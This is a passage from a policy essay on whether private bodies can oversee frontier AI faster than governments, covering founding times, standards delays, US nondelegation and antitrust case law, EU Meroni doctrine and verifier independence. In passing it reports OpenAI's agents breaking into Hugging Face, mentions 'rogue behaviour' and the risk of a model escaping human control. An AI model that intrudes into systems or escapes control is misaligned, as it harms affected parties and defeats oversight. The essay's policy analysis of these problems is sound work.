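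Marchant concludes that society needs new legal tools, which could include private ones. But the pacing problem is a reason for private oversight only if private bodies avoid whatever slows governments down. Legislatures are slow partly because many people have a stake in the result and ways to object. A private committee whose decisions matter may attract the same people and be slowed by their objections.

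### Some dated cases

The cases below are not a random sample, and the planned dates may slip.

| Case | What it measures | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Founding | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Founding | OpenAI confirmed the work, 15 September 2026 | Launch, end of 2026 or early 2027 (planned) | 3 to 6 months (planned) |
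| California's verifier scheme | Founding | SB 813 signed, 9 September 2026 | Deadline for the state to set it up, 1 January 2028 (planned) | 16 months (planned) |
| SB 813 itself | Writing a rule | Introduced, February 2025 | Signed, 9 September 2026 | 19 months |
| Typical ISO standard | Writing a rule | Proposal | Publication | About 3 years |
| EU AI Act | Writing a rule | Proposed, April 2021 | Signed, June 2024 | 38 months |
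| First EU standard for the Act | Writing a rule | Requested, May 2023 | Cited, October 2026 | 41 months |
| White House accord | Arranging checks | Signed, 29 September 2026 | External auditors hired, 31 December 2026 (planned) | 3 months (planned) |
| June 2026 executive order | Checking | Developer gives the government access | Public release | Up to 30 days, voluntary |

### Founding an overseer

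Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for their standards body. They saved time by going ahead without it, but they gave up the most obvious way to make members obey.

Governments can also set up a body quickly if they don't give it legal powers. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in funding. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, and the United States announced its own institute, now CAISI, the same week. The British institute could test only the models that companies agreed to share.

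The White House's Super Intelligence Force took even less time. President Trump had named its four leaders by 4 October 2026, within a week of the accord. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). By 16 October it was working to a 120-day deadline and telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

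Public bodies take longer when they depend on a new law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the EU did not appoint its panel of 60 independent experts until June 2026, a date given in Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Private bodies are therefore quicker to set up than bodies that need legislation, but not clearly quicker than those a president or minister can create alone. In both sectors, the bodies set up fastest have had little power to compel anyone.

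### Writing a rule

Wikipedia's editors replaced their rule on AI-written articles in less than a month. The private committees writing Europe's AI standards have been much slower. The European Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025 but could not cite the first one until October 2026. That first standard took 41 months, three months longer than legislators took to pass the whole AI Act.

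The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because legislators were still changing the Act during the first year of drafting, the Commission revised its request in 2025, and the last three months passed after the private bodies had adopted the standard. But the delay also helped push back the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 and it became law in July 2026, so legislators changed the timetable in about eight months, before the committees had any standard ready for companies to use.

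Opponents of a law can cite slow standards-setting as a reason not to pass it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and its companion bill partly because national and international AI standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). If legislators always waited for standards, a company that disliked regulation could delay it by slowing the work of the standards committee.

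Some private committees never finish their work. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for websites, set up a group to standardise "Do Not Track", a signal that a browser could send to ask websites not to follow its user around the internet. Advertisers and privacy advocates argued for years about what websites should have to do in response, and the group closed in January 2019 without a finished standard. By contrast, California's legislature passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, one week after its sponsors produced the text, to keep a rival proposal off the ballot.

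The best statistical evidence on why committees slow down comes from the IETF, the internet standards body. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown there between 1993 and 2003 to the arrival of commercial interests. Simcoe's 2010 manuscript analyses 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, and those that became standards took 774 days on average, just over two years. A developer releasing a new model every four months would release six in that time.

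Simcoe measured how much money was at stake in each group's work by the share of email addresses on its mailing list that came from the private sector. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across the IETF, it rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001.

Groups with more company employees might have been slower only because they worked on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment but does not endorse. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If harder problems explained the delays, both kinds should have slowed down.

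Greater private-sector participation slowed standards down. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents, so a rise of 30 points added 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other versions of the comparison gave 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, or about five months to a year for a 30-point rise. The highest figure came from a version that tried to correct for authors moving controversial drafts out of the standards process.

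The delays were longest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies were building new products. One group working on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL, which were already fighting over the issue. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in negotiations. A charity that proposed an AI standard might have the same problem.

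Some of this delay may have been useful, since Simcoe points out that a committee can find a better design if it keeps looking. But the IETF is probably a favourable case, because companies that disagree about a protocol still want one. A company that dislikes an AI safety rule may prefer no rule, so it has a reason to delay as long as it can.

A government can sometimes help a private committee decide faster. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. In their model, a neutral outsider who breaks the deadlock can improve the result even without knowing which proposal is better. Thomas proposes giving an AI self-regulator's supervisor the power to impose a deadline, which could have a similar effect.

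Private bodies write rules faster than legislatures when the rules cost their members little money, but there is little evidence that they would be faster when a rule would cost companies a lot.

### Checking a system

An earlier version of the June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The administration cut this to 30 days after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Hassabis later proposed the same 30-day limit for an industry-funded body. How much time a tester gets therefore depends more on how long developers will wait than on whether the tester is public or private.

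A private tester probably has an advantage in hiring, because it can offer higher salaries and doesn't have to follow civil service hiring rules. The US government launched its Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit cybersecurity experts, but only ten had started work by late May 2026. Still, governments can overcome this problem. Britain's AI Safety Institute published its first test results, on five models, in May 2024, about 13 months after the government announced the original taskforce.

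Testers also need computing power. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the independent testing organisation METR investigated. Stan reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is 4 per cent of CAISI's annual budget. An overseer that had to pay for its own computing might investigate later or less thoroughly.

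The accord may produce private checks soon, though the companies and the government took 65 days to agree on any deadlines, and the audits still have no end date. A government review has a similar weakness if a developer can refuse to take part.

Private testers can probably start sooner than government ones. Once both have the same staff, computing power and access to a model, there is little reason to expect the private tester to finish first.

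### Acting on a finding

Governments can act within days when they already have the necessary power. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, though more than four months after the first.

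Private companies can be just as quick. On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* published an article about videos of child abuse on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site six days later. Other private bodies are much slower. Meta's Oversight Board took about nine months to rule on the Haifa video.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an outside tester discovers that a model can take control of the pumps in a city's water supply. The model runs on computers that the developer rents from a cloud company. The developer disputes the finding and keeps selling access. The table gives rough estimates of when each of five routes might produce a response.

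| Route | Estimated response | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | By 7 March 2027 | Visa and Mastercard acted in six days |
| Agency order | 4 to 15 March 2027 | The 737 MAX order took three days and Italy's took ten; a few extra days allow for a dispute |
| Self-regulator | July 2027 to January 2028 | Three months to draft a rule, plus the 45 to 240 days that the SEC has to decide on most FINRA rules |
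| Standards committee | April 2029 to August 2030 | 774 days at the IETF; 41 months for the first EU standard |
| Statute | Early 2030 | SB 813 will take nearly three years from introduction to a working scheme |

A cloud company can act before a government if its contract lets it cut off a customer whose product is dangerous. It might not want to, since a large AI developer is a valuable customer. If the contract has no such clause, the company would have to negotiate one, perhaps when the contract comes up for renewal.

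The agency order depends on an earlier law in the same way. Italy's authority could act in ten days because the EU had adopted its main privacy law seven years before. If no law gives an agency power over a dangerous model, Congress has to pass one, and the estimated time rises from days to years. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would fill this gap if Congress passed the bill.

The estimate for a self-regulator assumes that it has a government supervisor like FINRA's and needs a new rule. The three months for drafting are a guess. A self-regulator that already had a suitable rule could bring a case against the developer sooner. The authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no supervisor to wait for, so its members could agree on a new rule in a week. But if the developer were not a member, or ignored the rule, the model would stay on sale.

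A standards committee or legislature would take far longer, but a standard or statute could require every developer to test for the same danger before release, while the cloud company and the agency could stop only one model. If the discovery frightened legislators, they could also pass a statute much sooner than estimated. California passed its privacy law in one week.

Both public and private bodies act on a finding faster when they already have the power to do so than when they must first obtain it. Private bodies are faster mainly where no suitable law exists and a company, such as the cloud provider, already has a contract it can use.

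### The price of speed

A slow process gives people time to learn about a decision, argue against it and appeal. Much of the speed in these cases came from skipping some of those steps.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they adopt it, but a president can issue an executive order without doing either. The public had no formal chance to comment on the June order, yet companies knew enough about the earlier version to get it withdrawn two weeks before the president signed its replacement. Skipping public notice therefore favoured people who already had contacts in the White House.

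Likewise, nobody signed the White House accord on behalf of the workers, customers or foreign governments that the companies' models affect. Including them would probably have taken longer than a few weeks, and Simcoe's results suggest that groups with little to offer in return would have struggled to get what they wanted.

The lack of a hearing matters most when the decision is wrong. If the cloud company in the example cut off the model on 7 March, a hospital that used the same model to read X-rays would lose it too, without warning. The developer could sue the cloud company for breach of contract, but the hospital would probably have no contract with the cloud company and nobody to appeal to. After Visa and Mastercard left Pornhub, performers who had posted legal videos of themselves also lost income.

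Legislators make mistakes when they hurry as well. California had to correct its privacy law within three months of passing it.

An overseer that acts first and holds the hearing soon afterwards can keep some of the speed and some of these protections. Italy's order was provisional and gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it would do. Debian lets its members put a leader's decision on hold until they can vote on it. An AI overseer could suspend a model for 14 days, hear from the developer and its customers during that time, and let the suspension lapse unless an independent panel renewed it. This works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it back on if the overseer was wrong, but not for a model whose weights are already public.

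## What does the law allow a government to hand to a private overseer?

In the United States, a government generally can't give a private body the power to stop an unwilling company's dangerous AI model unless a public agency controls how the body uses that power. This limit is called the private nondelegation doctrine, and courts disagree about how much control is enough. A private overseer could act fastest if it could stop a model without that control.

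### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down, partly because it was "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress had given the power to businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they could bind, rather than to officials, whom courts presume to be disinterested.

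Congress tried again with a law that let local boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and the commission set the final prices.

Under these cases, a private body may help an agency carry out a law as long as the agency keeps the final say. A private body could therefore draft the test that every frontier model must pass, provided an agency could rewrite the test, but three AI companies could not on their own set the pass mark for a fourth.

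Courts then largely ignored the doctrine for decades. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), said academics and courts both treated it as dead, but that a challenge to FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, could revive it.

### Horse racing

The most detailed recent rulings concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority, much as the SEC oversees FINRA. At first, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

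The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in November 2022 that this gave the Authority too much power. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Three appeals courts have since accepted the rule-making part of the scheme, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

They still disagree about enforcement. The Authority's investigators can demand records, search barns and charge people without asking the FTC. In one case, they found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. The Authority conceded that the vet had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it, but he was still fined $5,000 and banned from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

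In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, reasoned that the FTC's review comes too late, after the private body has already investigated, searched and punished someone. If the accused person settles, the FTC may never review the case. Duncan argued by analogy that if a city let car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

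The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC controls the Authority because it can rewrite the rules for investigations beforehand and reconsider any penalty from scratch afterwards.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends this view with the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself. The government needed only one example, because the challengers attacked the whole law and had to show that it could never be applied validly. But the example involves no search or demand for documents. An AI overseer would want to examine a company's unreleased models and internal messages, which is much closer to searching the vet's trailer.

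Both courts had to consider FCC v. Consumers' Research, a June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the role of a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy programme. The company has an advisory role and must follow the commission's rules, and anyone it harms can ask the commission for a fresh decision. The Sixth Circuit thought the Authority was in a similar position, but the Fifth Circuit thought that a body with the power to search and fine people was doing far more than advising.

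In August 2026 the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

Congress could write an AI law that should satisfy either court by requiring an agency to approve each search, document demand and penalty in advance. That would be a heavy burden in horse racing, where the Authority had issued 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, but a much lighter one for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

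### Expulsion before review

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, challenged FINRA's power to expel members. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop breaking its rules, decided it had disobeyed, and begun a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. Since brokers need to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, Alpine could have been out of business by the time the SEC ruled.

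In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and barred FINRA from doing so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It let FINRA continue the proceeding, and the majority noted twice that FINRA was enforcing its own rules against Alpine rather than federal law. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reads this as a hint that a case about federal law might come out differently. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. FINRA had argued that Alpine's theory threatened "dozens of other self-regulatory organizations", according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023).

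Expulsion from a compulsory AI self-regulator could be just as damaging. If only members could release frontier models, an expelled developer would lose its main business, so an agency would probably have to review the expulsion before it took effect.

The same problem could arise without an expulsion. Suppose a law bans the release of a model until a private body approves it. If the body refuses, the model stays off the market while the developer appeals, so the refusal takes effect before any official has reviewed the decision. Congress could instead let the developer release the model after 30 days unless an agency orders it not to. The private testers would do the same work, but only a public official could block the model. But a slow or understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

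### Frazier's argument

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier applied these cases to AI in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a paper from August 2026. In its abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he begins with the familiar argument for delegation, that the government lacks expertise and moves too slowly. He adds that the science of testing models needs large investments that government institutions are poorly suited to make, and that other countries may more readily trust an independent evaluator than one run by the US government.

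Frazier considers this a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory power, but finds it incomplete because self-regulation has often failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers.

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) uses FINRA's history to explain the dilemma these barriers create. A private regulator that the government supervises loosely may use public power without answering to the public, but close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The SEC's control over brokers' self-regulators grew over the decades, and Frazier expects the same to happen with an AI version, especially if one body writes the rules, investigates, judges and punishes.

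Frazier would therefore split the work among several specialised private evaluators, each supervised by an existing agency. Evaluators of cyberattack risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and evaluators of biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for every evaluator.

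The private bodies could do research, write standards, test and audit systems, issue provisional certificates and recommend repairs. If a decision would force a company to disclose information, punish it or keep its model off the market, an agency would have to make the decision itself or review it promptly before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

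This design fits the recent rulings well because courts have objected much more to private enforcement than to private expertise. It would also let the testers update their methods without waiting for an official each time.

Splitting the work by subject is harder to justify. A single frontier model can write malicious code and give advice about viruses, so its developer would have to deal with several evaluators and several agencies. No existing agency is an obvious supervisor for the risk that a model escapes human control. Frazier expects agencies to supervise well because they already know their subjects. But a health department that knows about viruses may know little about testing language models, and Frazier himself assumes that the government lacks this knowledge when he argues for delegation.

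The dilemma may also be less severe for AI than for finance. The SEC supervises a body with more than 3,000 members, whereas an AI agency might have to review only a few blocked releases a year. If the agency were well staffed and had a short deadline, the constitutional requirement might delay a release by days rather than months.

### Appointing and removing the overseers

The US Constitution also limits who may use federal power. Under its Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior officers with the Senate's approval. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. FINRA's staff are not appointed in any of these ways.

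Zac Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too, because "the presidency can't be privatized". The foundation has made the same argument in the D.C. Circuit, in support of a man who wants the court to cancel a FINRA penalty. If the court agreed, a supervising agency's power to review penalties would not be enough to make such a body constitutional.

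FINRA argues that the clause doesn't apply to it because it is a private company. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument from the horse-racing Authority, though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The court relied on Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), in which an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting a political billboard. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because a special law had created it to serve public goals and the government permanently controlled the appointment of most of its directors.

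The designers of an AI overseer therefore face a difficult choice about who appoints its board. If the government appoints most of the members, the overseer might be more independent of the companies, but it could then count as part of the government. Its officials would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires, and it would have to respect the Bill of Rights when it searched or punished anyone. If the industry and independent experts choose the board, as Thomas proposes, the overseer probably counts as private, and the limits on delegation apply instead. Alpine made both arguments against FINRA, as alternatives.

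The rules on removing officials affect the agency that supervises a private overseer. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress can't restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably also covers other commissions that can sue, issue binding regulations and decide cases.

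A private overseer with compulsory powers must therefore answer to an agency whose leaders the president can probably dismiss. If the SEC supervised an AI self-regulator, a president who disliked a strict rule could replace the commissioners who supported it. The law could at least expose such interference by requiring the private testers to publish their conclusions, without the dangerous details, before the agency decides.

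### Rivals as judges

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which includes the right to a decision-maker with no financial stake in the result. In Gibson v. Berryhill (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that an Alabama board of self-employed optometrists could not fairly judge optometrists who worked for a company. Board members could have gained the customers of any optometrists whose licences they took away.

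The D.C. Circuit applied a similar principle to rule-making in 2016. Congress had given Amtrak a share of the power to write standards that affected freight railways, which compete with it for time on the same tracks. An arbitrator could have imposed Amtrak's version even if the government's railway agency objected. The court held that this violated due process. Two years later it accepted the scheme without the arbitration provision, because Amtrak then needed the agency's agreement.

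The horse-racing Authority also survived a due process challenge. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry, and the trial court found no proof that the directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors.

The greatest danger for an AI self-regulator would be having OpenAI and Google employees decide whether Anthropic could release a model, since each month of delay might bring their own companies more customers. FINRA can choose the industry members of its panels from thousands of firms, so it can more easily find people who don't compete with the accused. An AI self-regulator could let company employees explain the technical evidence and leave the decision to people with no stake in any developer.

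The right to a jury may limit penalties too. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a civil fine for fraud. *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan, 2026) raises the same concern about FINRA and the horse-racing Authority. The ruling's reach is unsettled, but an AI overseer that wanted large fines might have to ask an agency to sue for them in court.

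### State constitutions

These federal limits on delegation do not control how a state divides its own powers. State courts apply their own constitutions, and some restrict delegation more strictly than federal courts do.

Texas has one of the most detailed tests for when a legislature may delegate power to a private body. Its legislature had let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for a programme to wipe out the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton. The state's Supreme Court struck this down in Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen (1997) and listed eight factors for judges to weigh. They include whether a public body can review the private one, whether the people affected have a voice, whether the private decision-makers have a financial interest, and whether the private body both makes rules and applies them to individuals. A self-regulator run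 by AI developers would do badly on several of these factors.

California's courts are more permissive, but they expect the legislature to settle the fundamental policy questions itself and provide safeguards against abuse. SB 813, the state's law on licensed verifiers, is probably safe because nobody has to hire a verifier. It might be more vulnerable if the state later made certification compulsory but still let each verifier propose its own measure of acceptable risk, since how much risk to accept is arguably the fundamental policy question.

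States also adopt private standards into law, as they do with fire codes. Some state courts let a legislature adopt the current edition of a code but not future editions in advance, because its private authors could then change the law without the legislature's approval. A state with such a rule would have to re-adopt an AI standard each time it changed. That might be manageable for a standard updated yearly, but if a testing method changed every month, the law would soon require an outdated version.

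### Antitrust

Rival companies do not need delegated government power to agree on safety rules, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Competitors harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust law generally allows companies to agree on how to measure something. The danger is that they use the measurement to damage a rival, as happened in American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982). The society published safety codes for boilers, and one of its committees included an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device. Hydrolevel sold a competing device. The executive helped arrange an official-looking letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the dominant company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing, because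 the people responsible had acted with its apparent authority.

A company can also break the law without breaking the standards body's rules. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that would later adopt the code, which antitrust law normally allows. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because people with a financial interest had effectively set the standard in a private meeting. An AI developer that filled a committee with its supporters to get open-weight models declared unsafe could face a similar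 claim.

An agreement to delay releases is riskier still. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers that agreed to postpone their next models for six months might have a better argument, because they would be delaying a product they believed to be dangerous rather than protecting their prices. But they would still be limiting what customers could buy, and a court might not accept safety as an excuse.

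Encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. Oil companies that propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials knew and approved, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940). The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but that wouldn't stop Cohere or a customer from suing. A 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards body might owe, but only if the body's procedures are open and balanced, and the law doesn't cover the companies that take part.

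A state can protect an agreement from antitrust law if it actually supervises the agreement. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters telling people without dental licences to stop offering teeth whitening. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, although it was officially a state agency. For such a board to have immunity, a state official with no stake in the market must review its decisions and be able to veto or change them.

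Congress can write an antitrust exemption into a federal law. The Supreme Court has also held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two clearly conflict and the SEC actively regulates the conduct. A self-regulator under a federal agency could therefore coordinate a delay with much less antitrust risk than the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

### The Meroni doctrine

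European law has a similar limit. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won in 1958.

The Court of Justice ruled that a European institution can delegate only clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, and must be able to check how that body uses them. It can't delegate wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty assigned it to. The outside body must also follow the rules that would have bound the institution, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

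The Court relaxed this limit in 2014. An EU regulation had let the European Securities and Markets Authority temporarily ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) during a financial emergency. Britain argued that this gave the authority too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation set detailed conditions for using it and courts could review each ban. Deciding whether markets face a serious threat takes considerable judgement, so the Court accepted more discretion than it had in 1958.

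The relaxation helps private overseers less than public ones. The Court pointed out that EU legislators had created the securities authority but not the private bodies in Meroni. An EU agency for AI could probably get emergency powers if the law defined them carefully, but a private association of developers probably could not.

Private committees write Europe's AI standards, but the Commission decides whether to give them legal effect. If a committee decided what level of accuracy was "appropriate" and the Commission felt unable to question that decision, a challenger could argue under Meroni that the committee was making policy.

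### Three designs compared

Suppose outside testers find that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer wants to release it anyway. The table compares the U.S. legal risks for three kinds of private overseer that might try to stop the release.

| | Voluntary body of developers | Compulsory self-regulator under an agency | Optional certification by licensed verifiers |
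|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do about the model? | Criticise or expel the developer | Block the release, if the agency agrees | Refuse a certificate |
| Private nondelegation | Little risk, because members consent | Low risk for rules the agency can change; high for private penalties | Little risk while certification is optional |
| Appointments Clause | Little risk | Unsettled | Little risk |
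| Due process | Little risk | High if rivals decide the case | Low if verifiers have no ties to rivals |
| Antitrust | High for any joint delay | Low if federal law allows the conduct | Low, unless developers control the criteria |

The voluntary body's greatest legal risk is antitrust. It could publish a test for weapons risks and report that a model failed. But if its members agreed to hold back all their models until the problem was solved, they might have to defend the agreement in court, even if it was sensible. The body would also lose much of its constitutional protection if Congress made membership compulsory. A supporter of an AI self-regulator calls this "the constitutional hinge" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Membership in Hassabis's proposed body would eventually become compulsory, as Nguyen and colleagues note, so its founders would need to plan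 for the stricter rules from the beginning.

A compulsory self-regulator is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it tries to stop a model's release. The safest procedure is for its staff to send their evidence to the agency, which issues the order within a fixed deadline. If the private body itself blocks the release and the agency reviews the decision a month later, the developer can rely on both Alpine and the Fifth Circuit's horse-racing decision. Even with good procedures, the body could still be challenged under the Appointments Clause, since the Supreme Court has not decided whether FINRA's structure is lawful.

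Optional certification is the easiest of the three to defend, largely because a developer can release its model without it. It becomes harder to defend if lawmakers attach a large legal benefit to the certificate. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer could avoid lawsuits from people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model. Legislators can limit lawsuits themselves, but here a private body would decide which developers got the protection, using standards it had written. The victims would lose their right to sue because of a decision they had no part in.

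Under the draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan, licensed verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its risk of catastrophe. This arrangement is harder to classify. If CAISI could reject a verifier's judgement and substitute its own, the arrangement would resemble the coal boards that the Supreme Court upheld in 1940. The bill would be much harder to defend if the verifier's judgement were final.

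## Can an overseer stay independent of the firms it checks?

If a developer chooses its verifier, pays it and can replace it the following year, people have reason to distrust the verifier, as they would a judge who profits from the verdict.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that most plans for licensed verifiers have this flaw. These plans include a new pilot scheme in Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft and reached the House of Representatives in July 2026.

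### Why lenient verifiers might win

Weil points out that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier that wants repeat business a reason to grade gently. Some verifiers will resist, but developers can shop around, so strict verifiers must relax their standards or lose clients to lenient ones. The competition that was supposed to make private verifiers better than a government agency therefore makes them worse.

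Customers could in theory keep paid verifiers strict by refusing to buy from developers who use lenient ones. Manufacturers of electrical goods pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American body, to test their products. Weil thinks UL stays rigorous because a faulty toaster would usually burn the person who bought it. Much of the danger from a frontier model falls on strangers, such as a company that a rogue model hacks, and the model's buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. This is truer of some harms than others. A bank that buys a model cares whether it leaks the bank's records, so a paid verifier has more reason to be strict about leaks than about biological weapons.

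Supporters of licensing reply that government can withdraw the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that a government able to check the verifiers' technical judgements would have little need for verifiers.

An example shows why the government's ability to spot leniency matters. Suppose ten developers must each hire one of two verifiers, which charge the same fee and make a profit of $500,000 a year on each client. The strict verifier finds problems that cost a developer $10 million a year in repairs and delays. The lenient one finds only $1 million worth. A developer that cares only about cost saves $9 million a year by choosing the lenient verifier. If all ten do so, the lenient verifier makes $5 million a year and the strict one makes nothing. If both were strict, they could share the clients and make $2.5 million each.

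The table shows the lenient verifier's expected profit over ten years, ignoring interest, if the government might catch it at the end of each year and withdraw its licence.

| Chance of losing the licence each year | Expected profit if lenient | Profit if both verifiers are strict |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $25 million |
| 10 per cent | $33 million | $25 million |
| 50 per cent | $10 million | $25 million |

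In this example, leniency stops being profitable once the yearly chance of losing the licence reaches about 17 per cent, so officials would have to catch a lenient verifier within about six years on average. Since a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes, they would have to repeat some of the verifier's tests themselves. Weil is right that this would take expertise, but repeating one review in ten takes far fewer experts than doing all ten, so licensing could still save the government a lot of work.

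### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that insurers do the verification. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance that pays when its models harm someone. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire an evaluator to do it, and could make cover conditional on fixing a problem. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

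Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, so if it charges only $1 million to win the developer's business, it loses $9 million a year on average. A paid verifier that misjudged the risk in the same way would owe the victims nothing unless a court found it liable.

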